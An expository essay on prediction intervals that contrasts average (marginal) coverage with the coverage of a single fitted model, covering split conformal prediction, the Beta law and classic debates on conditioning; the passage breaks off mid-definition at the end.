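# Averaged and conditional guarantees for the predictions of a fitted model

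## What a confidence statement about a prediction averages over

A prediction interval is a range of values, computed from past data, that should contain a future observation with a stated probability, often 95%. Engineers use such intervals to stock spare parts, hospitals use them as reference ranges for blood tests, and machine learning practitioners attach them to the outputs of models too complicated to analyse directly. The 95% is how often the procedure would succeed if someone repeatedly drew new data, recomputed the interval and checked it against a new observation. The user of an interval has usually drawn data only once, and statisticians have disagreed about how useful the figure is to that user since Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman fell out over the question in the 1930s. Machine learning has made the question more important, because a company may train one model and then rely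 on it for a great many predictions.

Suppose an estate agent wants to predict what flats will sell for. Her training data are records of 200 sales, each with an input (floor area, district, age of the building) and an outcome (the price). A method, which much of the literature calls an "algorithm", is the whole procedure that turns any such set of records into a way of making predictions, for instance "fit a line by least squares, then add a margin on both sides". Applying the method to her 200 sales gives one fitted model, with particular coefficients and a particular margin. For a new case, a flat with known features and an unknown price, the fitted model returns a prediction set, say £310,000 to £372,000. A colleague who applied the same method to 200 other sales from the same market would get a different fitted model and quote a different range for the same flat.

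Industrial users are in the same position, with more at stake. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes a manufacturer that put 10,000 units of a product into service and saw 80 fail within 48 months. Management asked for an interval for the number of failures among the remaining 9,920 over the next year. Companies use such predictions to decide on recalls, and each decision is based on one interval computed from one failure record.

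### Two coverage probabilities

Write D for all the data that go into the fitted model, (X, Y) for the input and outcome of a new case, and C_D(X) for the prediction set that the fitted model reports at X. The data and the new case come independently from the same unknown distribution. Average coverage is the probability

P( Y ∈ C_D(X) ), with both D and (X, Y) drawn afresh.

The usual name for it is marginal coverage. A method with a 95% guarantee keeps this number at 95% or more. The coverage of the fitted model is the same probability with the data held fixed:

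cov(D) = P( Y ∈ C_D(X) | D ), with only (X, Y) drawn afresh.

For the estate agent, cov(D) is the share of all future flats whose price will fall inside the range that her particular model gives. It depends on D, so before anyone has collected the data it is itself a random quantity. The law of iterated expectations connects the two:

P( Y ∈ C_D(X) ) = E[ cov(D) ].

Average coverage is the mean of the fitted models' coverages over all the data sets that could have come up. If half of all data sets led to 92% coverage and the other half to 98%, the method's average coverage would be 95%, but no user's model would cover exactly 95% of new cases.

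The averaging was explicit in the early literature. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) reports that Fisher derived an interval for a new normal observation in 1935, and that Samuel Wilks described the same limits in 1941 as ones that "include on the average a proportion a of the universe between them". The term "prediction interval" seems to date from 1953 and doesn't mention the averaging.

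Average coverage is useful because it is a fixed property of the method, as Tian, Meng and colleagues point out, so one can calculate it in advance and use it to compare methods. The argument for coverage given the data, cov(D), is that it fits what users actually do. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, observe that judging an interval by its average coverage means treating the data as still unseen, although the analyst has already fitted a model to them. They add that coverage given the data is the more fundamental of the two. If cov(D) is close to 95% for nearly every data set, average coverage must also be close to 95%, but the converse does not hold.

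### Ten draws from a normal distribution

How much the two numbers differ is easiest to see where everything can be calculated. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation 1, there are no inputs, and the data are ten draws with sample mean m. The standard 95% prediction interval for an eleventh draw Y is

m ± 1.96·√(1 + 1/10), or about m ± 2.056.

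The factor under the root accounts for two sources of error. The new draw varies around μ with variance 1, and the sample mean varies around μ with variance 1/10, so the difference Y − m has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.1. Average coverage is therefore exactly 95%, whatever μ is. (An analyst who forgot the second source and used m ± 1.96 would have an average coverage of about 93.8%.)

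Now hold the ten draws fixed. The sample mean is then just a number, and it misses μ by some amount e = m − μ. Only Y is still random, and the coverage of this fitted interval is

cov(D) = Φ(e + 2.056) − Φ(e − 2.056),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The standard error of the sample mean is 1/√10, about 0.316, which gives these values:

| Error of the sample mean | Coverage of the fitted interval | Samples with an error at least this large |
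| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96.0% | 100% |
| 1 standard error | 95.0% | 32% |
| 2 standard errors | 91.9% | 4.6% |
| 3 standard errors | 86.5% | 0.3% |

An approximation that Zhang and Politis derive for linear regression with normal errors makes the pattern plain. For ten draws it becomes

cov(D) ≈ 0.95 + 0.115·(1/10 − e²).

Over repeated samples e² averages exactly 1/10, so the term in brackets averages zero and the mean coverage is 95%. The term is positive whenever the sample mean lies within one standard error of the true mean, which happens in about 68% of samples. Roughly two thirds of users therefore get coverage above 95%, by at most about one percentage point, and the rest get less than 95%, occasionally much less.

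In this example the loss is mild for most purposes, but it can't be calculated from the data because e depends on the unknown μ. Shafer and Vovk (2007) make the same point in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* about Fisher's interval, which also allows for an unknown standard deviation. They note that a conditional probability given the data exists, but it involves the unknown mean and variance.

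One of their examples is an exception because the true distribution is known. In 1900 Emanuel Czuber's students drew balls with replacement from an urn holding six, numbered 1 to 6, and recorded how often ball 1 came up in each set of 100 draws. From the first 19 counts, Fisher's formula predicts with 95% confidence that the twentieth will be a whole number from 10 to 23. It was 16. With a fair urn, the counts follow a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 1/6, which puts about 94.1% of its probability on the numbers from 10 to 23. The fitted interval therefore covers about 94.1% of future counts, a figure nobody could have calculated from the 19 counts alone.

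### The all-or-nothing case

The expectation identity does not guarantee a spread this small. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the extreme that a 95% average guarantee permits. For 95% of possible data sets, the fitted model covers every future case, and for the other 5% it covers none. The mean coverage is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%, so the guarantee holds.

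A contrived method shows that the extreme is attainable. It rolls a twenty-sided die once, while fitting the model, then reports the empty set for every new case if the roll is 1 and the entire number line otherwise. A user would notice either output. Shafer and Vovk mention milder versions that arise with serious methods when there are only two possible labels. A valid 95% prediction set may contain both labels, and is then certainly right, or contain neither, and is then certainly wrong. A method whose bad fitted models return ordinary-looking intervals would be more troubling, because the user might not notice the problem.

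The loss to a user in such a case depends on which long run she is in. Neyman justified 95% confidence by arguing that a statistician who applies such procedures to many separate problems will be right in about 95% of them, even if the problems are unrelated. Each problem brings its own data, so lucky and unlucky data sets average out. Shafer and Vovk instead study a single growing data set, with the analyst recomputing the interval after each new outcome. They show that the successes of Fisher's interval are statistically independent from one prediction to the next, even though the predictions share most of their data, so about 95% of the predictions will be correct here too.

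The estate agent who fits her model once and then prices ten thousand flats with it has a success rate that settles at cov(D). In the normal example, with a sample mean two standard errors off, ten thousand predictions would produce around 810 misses instead of the 500 implied by the nominal 95% level, and making more predictions would not lower the miss rate. In the all-or-nothing case, she would be right every time or wrong every time.

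### An outcome, a mean and an error rate

"The interval covers the truth" can refer to different truths, and what happens when one fixes the data depends on which is meant. The agent might want an interval for

- a future outcome, such as the price this particular flat will fetch;
- the true mean at an input, meaning the average price over all flats with the same floor area, district and age;
- the error rate of her fitted model, such as the share of future flats whose price will fall outside its range.

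The mean is a constant, so an interval for it is random only through the data. Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, considered a sample that gives the limits 1 and 2. He asked whether there is then a 95% probability that the constant lies between 1 and 2. His answer was "obviously in the negative", because the probability is one if the constant lies there and zero if it does not.

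Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, writes this out with an indicator Z that equals 1 when the interval covers the constant and 0 when it misses. Before the data arrive, Z has expectation 0.95. Given all the data, its expectation is Z itself, either 0 or 1, and averaging these values over the possible data sets gives 0.95 again. This is the same identity as before, but the all-or-nothing split that is the worst case for a prediction is the only possible case for a fixed target, since 95% of data sets lead to an interval that covers it and 5% to one that misses.

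Some statisticians find it perverse to stop there. Lee (2026) compares the situation to a flu test in a companion paper, *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*. A patient who tests positive either has the flu or does not, but if the test has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, and the prevalence is 10%, her physician will still work with a probability of 81%. Lee concludes that the probability is 0 or 1 for someone who conditions on everything, and that other levels of conditioning are just as legitimate within the same model. That seems right, but the comparison is less helpful for the mean price of a flat, because the 81% depends on a known prevalence among patients and an unknown constant has no such frequency.

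The problem does not arise for a future outcome, because the sale price of the next flat is still undetermined after the agent fixes all 200 records, the coefficients and the margin. So cov(D) is an ordinary probability that can take any value from 0 to 1. The agent does not know its value, because it depends on the unknown distribution the flats come from.

She may try to remedy that by estimating cov(D). But once the data are fixed, cov(D) is a constant, equal to one minus the error rate in the list above. A confidence statement about it is either right or wrong, and its 95% or 99% again refers to other data sets she could have drawn. Guarantees for a fitted model therefore typically carry two probabilities, one for new cases and one for the data.

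### What one may hold fixed

Between averaging over everything and fixing everything there is a good deal of room. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, distinguishes eight notions of validity, according to whether one conditions on the training set, the new input, the new outcome, some combination of these, or nothing at all. Statisticians outside machine learning have added others. The ones that matter most here are these:

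- Conditioning on the training data, together with any data used to set the width of the intervals, gives the coverage of the fitted model and leaves only the new case random.
- Conditioning on the input gives input-conditional coverage, which matters because, in Vovk's example, a 5% error rate overall can consist of 10% for men and 0% for women.
- Conditioning on an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity, restricts the average to data sets that share this feature with the one observed, for instance those that happened to be equally informative.
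- Conditioning on the selected model restricts the average to data sets that would have led the analyst to choose the same model.

Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting another. A fitted model may cover 95% of all future flats but do badly on large ones. A method can also reach 95% coverage at every floor area, averaged over training sets, even though some of the models it produces have poor coverage at every floor area.

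### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The normal example relied on knowing the shape of the distribution. In machine learning people rarely know it, so they want distribution-free guarantees, which hold for every distribution the data might come from. Split conformal prediction is the simplest widely used method with such a guarantee. Vovk, who calls it inductive conformal prediction, traces it to work from 2002 intended to reduce the computation that earlier conformal methods required. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the standard recipe, which runs as follows for the agent's 200 sales and a target of 95%.

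1. Divide the sales at random into 101 for training and 99 for a calibration set, which plays no part in the training.
2. Fit any prediction rule f to the 101 training sales. It can be a straight line or a neural network.
3. For each of the 99 calibration sales, compute the absolute error |y − f(x)|, the distance between the actual and the predicted price.
4. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(99 + 1), rounded up if necessary. With α = 0.05 this is the 95th. Call it q.
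5. For a new flat with input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The absolute error can be replaced by any score s(x, y) that the analyst fixes without looking at the calibration set and that takes larger values for more surprising pairs. The prediction set then consists of all outcomes y with s(x, y) ≤ q. The guarantee holds even if the prediction rule is bad, but the calibration errors are then large, which makes q large and the intervals wide. Too small a calibration set has a similar effect. With fewer than 19 calibration points, the formula for 95% gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the method has to return the whole number line.

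The proof of the guarantee is a counting argument. The new flat and the 99 calibration flats all come from the same distribution, and none of them influenced f, so, leaving ties aside, the new flat's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 100 errors. The interval contains the price exactly when the new error is among the 95 smallest, which has probability 95/100. The argument needs no assumption about the distribution of prices. Independence can also be weakened to exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 flats is equally probable.

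The step about equal ranks assumes that the calibration errors and the new error are all still to be drawn, so the 95% guarantee is an average over both. Once the agent has sorted her 99 errors and found that q is £31,000, the coverage of her fitted model is the share of future flats that will sell within £31,000 of the predicted price. That share may be 93% or 97%, depending on which 99 flats are in the calibration set, and it tends to be closer to 95% when that set is larger.

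## How far one fitted model's coverage strays from the average

For split conformal prediction, we can calculate exactly how much the fitted model's coverage varies from one calibration set to the next. We can do this without any information about flats or prices, because the answer is the same for every market and prediction rule.

### The Beta law

Suppose there are m calibration points and the threshold q is the k-th smallest of their scores, such as the agent's absolute errors. Suppose also that the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal. We can replace each score with its percentile among all future cases, so that a calibration sale whose error exceeds that of 80% of future flats gets the value 0.80. For a randomly drawn case, this value is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores, because 30% of cases always lie in the lowest 30%, and likewise for every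 other percentage.

The fitted model covers a new case when the new score is at most q. Its coverage is therefore the percentile of q itself, which is the k-th smallest of m independent uniform draws. That number is at most c exactly when at least k of the m draws are at most c, and each draw is at most c with probability c. Hence

P( cov(D) ≤ c ) = Σ (m choose j) · c^j · (1 − c)^(m − j), summed over j = k, …, m.

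This distribution is Beta(k, m + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(m + 1), the average coverage from the counting argument, and its variance is k(m + 1 − k) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)). As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the average guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage.

The estate agent used the 95th of 99 errors, so her coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one calibration set in forty would leave her with coverage below 90%. For a target of 90%, the formula gives these values:

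| Calibration points | Score used as threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10th smallest | 90.9% | 8.3 | 35% | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 | 43% | 11.2% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 2.1 | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 | 48% | about 0.0001% |

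The first row is easy to check by hand. With ten calibration points, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and coverage is below 85% only if all ten come from the lowest 85% of the population. The probability of that is 0.85^10, or 19.7%.

As the calibration set grows, shortfalls below 90% coverage become small, but the chance of one rises towards one half, because the method aims at an average of 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) illustrates this with synthetic data. With 1,000 calibration points, coverage varies little enough that the average guarantee describes the coverage a user will get, but with a much smaller set it varies too much for that.

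The formula does not include the size of the training set, so more training data may narrow the intervals but does not change the spread of their coverage.

Part of the spread in coverage comes from assuming nothing about the distribution. With ten draws from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is known, the textbook 90% prediction interval has coverage below 85% in about 4% of samples, compared with 20% for the distribution-free conformal interval. The normal interval uses the average of all ten values, whereas the conformal threshold at this sample size is a single extreme value.

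If ties are possible, the chance of low coverage is at most what the Beta law gives. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a simpler but looser bound of exp(−2mΔ²) on the chance that coverage falls short of its target by Δ or more. For 200 calibration points and a shortfall of at least five percentage points, this bound is 37%, while the exact figure is 1.5%.

Independence matters more here than for the average guarantee, which needs only exchangeability. Suppose someone draws 100 tickets with different scores from an urn, one by one, until it is empty. Every order is equally probable, so the average guarantee holds for the last ticket. But the first 99 tickets determine the last one, so coverage given those 99 is either 0 or 1. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, shows that if the exchangeable sequence can continue indefinitely,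 the share of future cases that the fitted model covers converges to a value that follows the same Beta law.

### A check on tissue images

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, compared the theory with a real classification task. Their data set, NCT-CRC-HE-100K, contains small image patches from stained slides of colon tissue. A model assigns each patch to one of nine tissue types, two of which are associated with colorectal cancer. A prediction set is a short list of types, such as "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma", and it covers the case if the correct type is on the list.

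They trained the classifier on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They split the first part into many separate calibration sets of 10 to 200 images and calibrated the same classifier on each. They used the second part to measure the coverage after each calibration. Seeing the spread in coverage requires repeating the calibration, which a hospital would do only once.

Kladny and colleagues set a target of 90% coverage and plotted results for calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images. Mean coverage over calibration sets was above 90% at all three sizes, as the average guarantee requires. With ten images, however, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% the formula gives. They report that this shortfall disappears at 200 images, but the formula still gives a 1.5% chance of coverage below 85%, which would be hard to see in a histogram.

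The close agreement is unsurprising, because dividing one collection at random guarantees that calibration and test images come from the same source, and the theory requires little else. New patients at a hospital with a different scanner would not meet that condition. The experiment is therefore close to a best case, but almost a fifth of the small calibration sets still performed badly.

Kladny and colleagues object mainly to how people use the theory. Introductions to conformal prediction often emphasize that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which could encourage a clinician with ten labelled images. Kladny and colleagues argue that this reading assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions, while a clinic would calibrate once and use the result on many patients.

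They also consider Vovk's 2012 formula, the known guarantee for a fixed calibration set, informative only when the set is very large, which seems too pessimistic. For continuous scores and the sizes in the table, the formula gives the same numbers as the Beta law, and a hospital with 200 labelled images would learn something useful from a 1.5% risk of coverage below 85%. They are right that the formula offers little reassurance with ten or fifty images.

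### Many predictions from one calibration

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that coverage is fixed once calibration is over. A user therefore keeps whatever level she happened to get. To see how this affects her record of hits and misses, suppose she makes N predictions with the fitted model. Let A = 1 − cov(D) be the model's miss rate, and let F be the fraction of the N predictions that miss.

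With the data held fixed, the misses are independent and each has probability A. The fraction F then has mean A and variance A(1 − A)/N. Averaging over the data as well gives, by the usual decomposition of a variance,

Var(F) = Var(A) + E[ A(1 − A) ] / N.

The second term is ordinary sampling noise, and it vanishes as N grows. The first does not contain N, so no number of predictions from the same fit will average it out. If the user instead drew a fresh calibration set before every prediction, all the misses would be independent and the whole variance would be E[A](1 − E[A])/N. With 50 calibration points and a 90% target, the standard deviation of the miss fraction, in percentage points, is as follows:

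| Number of predictions | One calibration set for all of them | A fresh calibration set for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

For a single prediction, the two arrangements are indistinguishable, which may be why the averaged guarantee looks natural in textbooks that assume one prediction per data set. After 1,000 predictions, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

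The same formula applies when someone checks a fitted model on N test cases. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that coverage measured on a small test set varies more than the Beta distribution implies, because the test set adds sampling noise.

Marques's proof contains a neat description of the dependence. Suppose the fitted model has covered j of its first N cases. To someone who knows only this record, and neither the scores nor their distribution, the probability that the model covers the next case is

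(k + j) / (m + N + 1).

With ten calibration points, the first prediction succeeds with probability 10/11, or 91%. After one miss, the probability for the second falls to 10/12, or 83%, and after two misses, the probability for the third is 10/13, or 77%. The probability falls because each miss is evidence that the threshold was too low to begin with, and every later prediction uses the same threshold.

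### Recalibrating after every outcome

A user experiences average coverage as a frequency if the data are renewed often enough. Fisher seems to have had in mind renewing all the data for every prediction. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2018), in *On-line predictive linear regression*, reconstruct how he proposed to verify his prediction intervals. He would draw a sample, compute the interval, check it against one further observation, then discard everything and start again with a new sample. The misses are independent and their frequency approaches the nominal level. Fisher conceded that ignoring the accumulated data was "a somewhat unnatural attitude" for a working scientist, and *Hedging predictions in machine learning* calls generating a new training set for each test case artificial.

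Vovk and colleagues call a method weakly valid if each prediction misses with the nominal probability, and strongly valid if the misses are also independent of one another. Under strong validity, the law of large numbers implies that the long-run frequency of misses will be close to the nominal level. Weak validity alone does not ensure this, for example when a user fits the model only once.

Conformal prediction achieves strong validity in the online setting, where the analyst sees each outcome and adds it to the data before making the next prediction. This generalises the result for Fisher's interval that Shafer and Vovk describe, and the proof uses only ranks. The prediction at step t misses when the newest case scores among the most unusual of the t cases seen so far. Given the unordered collection of those t cases, each is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance of a miss is the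 same whatever the collection contains. Whether step t was a miss depends on the order of the first t cases, but later predictions ignore that order, so the misses are independent.

The theorem has conditions, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set out:

- The data must be exchangeable.
- The score must treat the earlier cases symmetrically, without regard to their order.
- There must be no tied scores. Breaking ties at random also works, and without it the long-run miss rate can only be lower than the nominal one.
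- Every outcome must join the data before the next prediction.

A user who fits once does not meet the last condition, because misses are dependent when all new cases share the same fixed data set. The agent could meet the condition without refitting her prediction rule by adding the error of each completed sale to her list of calibration errors before she prices the next flat.

She may not learn the outcomes in time. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* gives the example of a mail sorting centre that reads postcodes automatically. If a human supplied the correct code for every letter, the centre would not need the algorithm. Feedback on every tenth letter is enough for the frequency of misses to converge to the nominal level, although the misses are no longer exactly independent. In general, the wait for the next label must become negligible compared with the number of letters already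 processed. Labels that arrive only at letters 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would be too rare.

A user who never receives another label makes every prediction from a single fixed training set. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* reports one test of this setting, with 7,291 handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing, in which the frequency of misses was still approximately the intended one. That is encouraging for large data sets, but a single split can't show how much the frequency would vary between training sets.

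### Correct in the long run and wrong at every step

Even in the online setting, the long-run frequency of misses can be correct while individual fitted models have the wrong coverage. An extreme example is quantile tracking, a method described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, which raises the threshold a little after every miss and lowers it a little after every hit. With a constant step size, the fraction of misses converges to the target for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. But if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the coverage of the current prediction set keeps swinging over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and the average is correct only because overcoverage and undercoverage cancel out. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate prevents these swings, provided that the distribution of the scores stabilizes.

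Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, propose a measure that does not allow such compensation. At each step t they take the coverage of the current prediction set given all past data, cov_t, and record its distance from the target. The training-conditional regret over T steps is the sum of the expected distances:

regret_T = Σ E| cov_t − (1 − α) |, summed over t = 1, …, T.

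The expectation still averages over data sets, but it averages the size of the gap, so coverage above the target on one data set cannot cancel coverage below it on another. Small regret implies good long-run coverage, but good long-run coverage does not imply small regret. Liang and colleagues prove this with a method that, much like the twenty-sided die from the all-or-nothing case, reports either everything or nothing. Rolling the die afresh for each prediction gives long-run coverage of exactly 95%, yet the expected gap is 9.5 percentage points at every step.

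Calibrating once on 50 points with a 90% target leaves an expected gap of roughly three percentage points per prediction, so the regret (the sum of these gaps) grows in proportion to the number of predictions, T. If the user recalibrates after every outcome, the expected gap after t outcomes is about 0.24/√t. The regret then grows only like √T, and the average gap over 10,000 predictions is about half a percentage point.

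Liang and colleagues show that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on the √T rate in the worst case, even when the distribution never changes. If the distribution changes abruptly N times, the best possible rate is √((N + 1)T). Their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing when the changes occur. It keeps a threshold fixed for a while, counts the misses over all recent stretches of time, and restarts when the count differs from its expected value by more than chance would explain.

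These results assume that the data are independent and that the scores have a continuous distribution and come from a model trained on separate data. They also assume that every outcome becomes known. A clinic that learns the true diagnosis for only a few of its patients cannot recalibrate or tell that it needs to.

### One hospital or four hundred

Suppose 400 hospitals each calibrate the same classifier on 50 of their own images, with a target of 90%, and then each use it on 10,000 patients. A health ministry that pools all four million predictions will find a miss rate of about 9.8%. The standard deviation of that rate is only 0.2 percentage points, because pooling 400 independent calibrations divides Var(A) by 400. The average guarantee suits the ministry if it cares about the total number of errors. It also gives the right probability for a patient who is equally likely to be at any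 of the hospitals.

Yet the table for the Beta law implies that about 45 of the 400 hospitals have coverage below 85%. Each of these will keep missing more than 15% of its cases until it recalibrates, and its patients do not benefit from low error counts at other hospitals. The director of a single hospital needs to know how likely hers is to be one of the 45, which depends on the lower tail of the Beta distribution. She can reduce that probability with a larger calibration set. Marques calculates that 227 calibration points are enough to bring coverage within five percentage points of 90% with 99% probability, but that bringing it within one percentage point takes 5,958.

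The ministry's position depends on the calibrations being separate. If one manufacturer calibrates the classifier on a single set of 50 images and sells the result to all 400 hospitals, averaging over hospitals no longer reduces the variance Var(A). There is then an 11% chance that coverage is below 85% at every hospital at once, which puts the ministry in the same position as the director.

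## The argument for judging an interval by the data actually seen

The ministry and the hospital director want different probabilities because the ministry counts across hospitals and the director across patients. Neyman and Fisher argued about a similar choice from the 1930s until Fisher's death in 1962. They mostly discussed intervals for an unknown constant. Once all the data are held fixed, such an interval either contains the constant or doesn't, so they disagreed about how much of the data to hold fixed. An analyst who has seen her sample knows, for instance, how spread out it was, and from that she may be able to tell that the stated 95% is too high or too low.

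### Neyman's long run and Fisher's recognisable subsets

In Neyman's theory, the 95% is a property of the rule for computing intervals. After computing an interval, the statistician should "state that the interval covers", in the words Lee quotes, and accept that about five such statements in a hundred will be false. This advice about how to act assigns no degree of belief to any single interval.

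Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, shows that Fisher's 1930 paper already contained the reasoning behind confidence intervals and justified it by how often the limits would be right in repeated trials. Fisher later changed his mind, which Zabell links to a debate with the statistician Maurice Bartlett. By 1956 Fisher held that a probability applies to the case at hand only if nobody can use the data to pick out a "recognisable subset", a group of cases in which the frequency is different. An insurer reasons the same way when it doesn't apply the average accident rate to a driver it knows is a courier.

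Fisher used this idea to criticize Bernard Welch's test for whether two normal populations have the same mean when their variances may differ. Casella recounts in *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* that Fisher considered only pairs of samples with equal sample variances. Among those pairs, Welch's test rejects a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate, whatever the unknown population variances are. Users can see from their data whether the sample variances are equal, so Fisher thought the stated rate was misleading for anyone who had such a pair.

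The two men disagreed about which frequency a user should quote, the one over all samples or the one over a subset of them. Both are ordinary long-run frequencies, and neither man disputed the other's arithmetic.

### Two instruments and a coin

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gave the standard example in favour of conditioning. In an interval version, a laboratory tosses a coin to choose which of two devices to use to measure a quantity θ. Both give normally distributed readings centred on θ, with a standard deviation of 1 for the good device and 10 for the poor one. The laboratory knows which device it used.

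The obvious 95% interval is the reading plus or minus 1.96 for the good device and 19.6 for the poor one. If only average coverage matters, the laboratory can do better by widening the intervals that are cheap to widen and narrowing the expensive ones:

| Rule | Half-width, good device | Half-width, poor device | Coverage, good device | Coverage, poor device | Average coverage | Average half-width |
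| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% for each device | 1.96 | 19.6 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 10.8 |
| 95% on average | 3 | 16.6 | 99.7% | 90.3% | 95% | 9.8 |

Increasing the good device's half-width from 1.96 to 3 adds about one unit and removes nearly all of its misses. The laboratory can then allow almost 10% misses with the poor device, which shortens that half-width by three units. Half-widths of about 2.7 and 16.8 would give the shortest average, but only slightly shorter than 3 and 16.6 give.

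A user who quotes 95% for a reading from the poor device is relying on the accuracy of a device she did not use. The coin toss is an ancillary statistic, since its distribution does not depend on θ, and Cox argued that one should average only over repetitions in which such a statistic takes its observed value.

Cox's own version tested whether θ is zero, and it shows how conditioning reduces power. The conditional test uses a 5% test for each device, rejecting when the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations. The most powerful test overall rejects at about 1.28 standard deviations for the poor device and 5 for the good one. If θ is really 10, the good device detects this almost always under either test, but the poor device does so 39% of the time under the more powerful test and 26% under the conditional one. Averaged over the coin toss, conditioning lowers the power from about 69% to 63%.

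Cox accepted that the more powerful test suits someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties. But he thought the test "surely no good" if the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have". A laboratory that publishes thousands of measurements and cares only about the total number of errors and the total length of its intervals might reasonably choose the second row of the table. Its readers, who may see only one measurement each, would want to know which device took it.

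### Two draws from a uniform distribution

In the two-instrument example, the user learns how good her data are from a coin toss that is separate from the measurements. In another standard example, the measurements themselves contain that information. Suppose an analyst takes two independent draws from a uniform distribution of length 1 centred on an unknown θ and reports the interval from the smaller draw to the larger. The interval misses θ only when both draws fall on the same side of θ, which happens half the time, so it is an exact 50% confidence interval.

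Let r be the range, the distance between the draws. Each draw is within half a unit of θ, so once r is known, the midpoint of the draws is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length 1 − r centred on θ. The span covers θ when the midpoint is within r/2 of it. This has probability r/(1 − r) if r is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

| Range r | Chance that the span covers θ | Share of samples with a range no larger | Length of an interval with 50% coverage at this range |
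| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2% | 4% | 0.49 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 19% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 44% | 0.375 |
| 0.40 | 67% | 64% | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 99% | 0.05 |

The span is narrow exactly when the data provide little information about θ. Draws of 0.99 and 1.01 look precise, but they leave every value of θ from 0.51 to 1.49 possible, and their span has a 2% chance of containing the true value. Draws of 0.51 and 1.49 confine θ to values from 0.99 to 1.01. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, points out that intervals chosen for their power, in the tradition of Neyman and Egon Pearson, are the same for both samples.

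The range is ancillary because changing θ shifts both draws by the same amount. An analyst who conditions on the range can report the midpoint plus or minus (1 − r)/4, which covers θ half the time at every range. The last column of the table gives the length of this interval, which averages 1/3, the same as the span's.

When r is above 1/2, the span contains values of θ that the data rule out. Trimming them off leaves an interval of length 1 − r and reduces the average length to 1/4 without reducing coverage. So an interval with 50% coverage at every range is, on average, a third longer than one with 50% coverage averaged over ranges. But when r is above 1/2, the trimmed interval contains every value of θ still possible, so it is odd to give it only 50% confidence.

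Seidenfeld, in *On After-Trial Properties of Best Neyman-Pearson Confidence Intervals*, argues that choosing an interval for its power and short expected length before the trial can misrepresent the result once the data are in. He had objected that the "best" interval in one of his examples is sometimes trivial, meaning that it must contain the true value. Mayo, in *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals*, replied that this treats a confidence level as a measure of final precision, which it was never meant to be. She also disputed that his interval was the best one. Her first point is correct about Neyman's theory, but a user who has seen her two draws wants to know the final precision, and the theory provides no number for it.

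The example is more favourable if the analyst wants to predict a third draw. On average the span contains it one time in three, since each of the three draws is equally likely to be the middle one. Once the first two draws are fixed, the chance is exactly r, because the span lies inside the unit interval over which the third draw is uniform. The analyst can therefore calculate the fitted model's coverage from the data without knowing θ. This requires knowing that the distribution is uniform and how wide it is, which users of prediction intervals almost never know.

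### Betting against the stated level

Neither Fisher nor Cox gave a general way to find the subsets that matter. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the search into a betting game. In Cousins's version, Peter announces 95% intervals and must accept bets on them at the matching odds of 19 to 1. Paula sees the same data and knows no more than Peter about the unknown quantity. After each sample, she decides whether to bet and on which side. If she has a strategy that makes money in the long run whatever the true value is, Peter ignored something in the data when he claimed 95%.

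The definitions follow from the game. Let γ be the stated level and C a set of possible samples. C is a relevant subset if, for some fixed c > 0, one of these holds for every value of the unknown θ:

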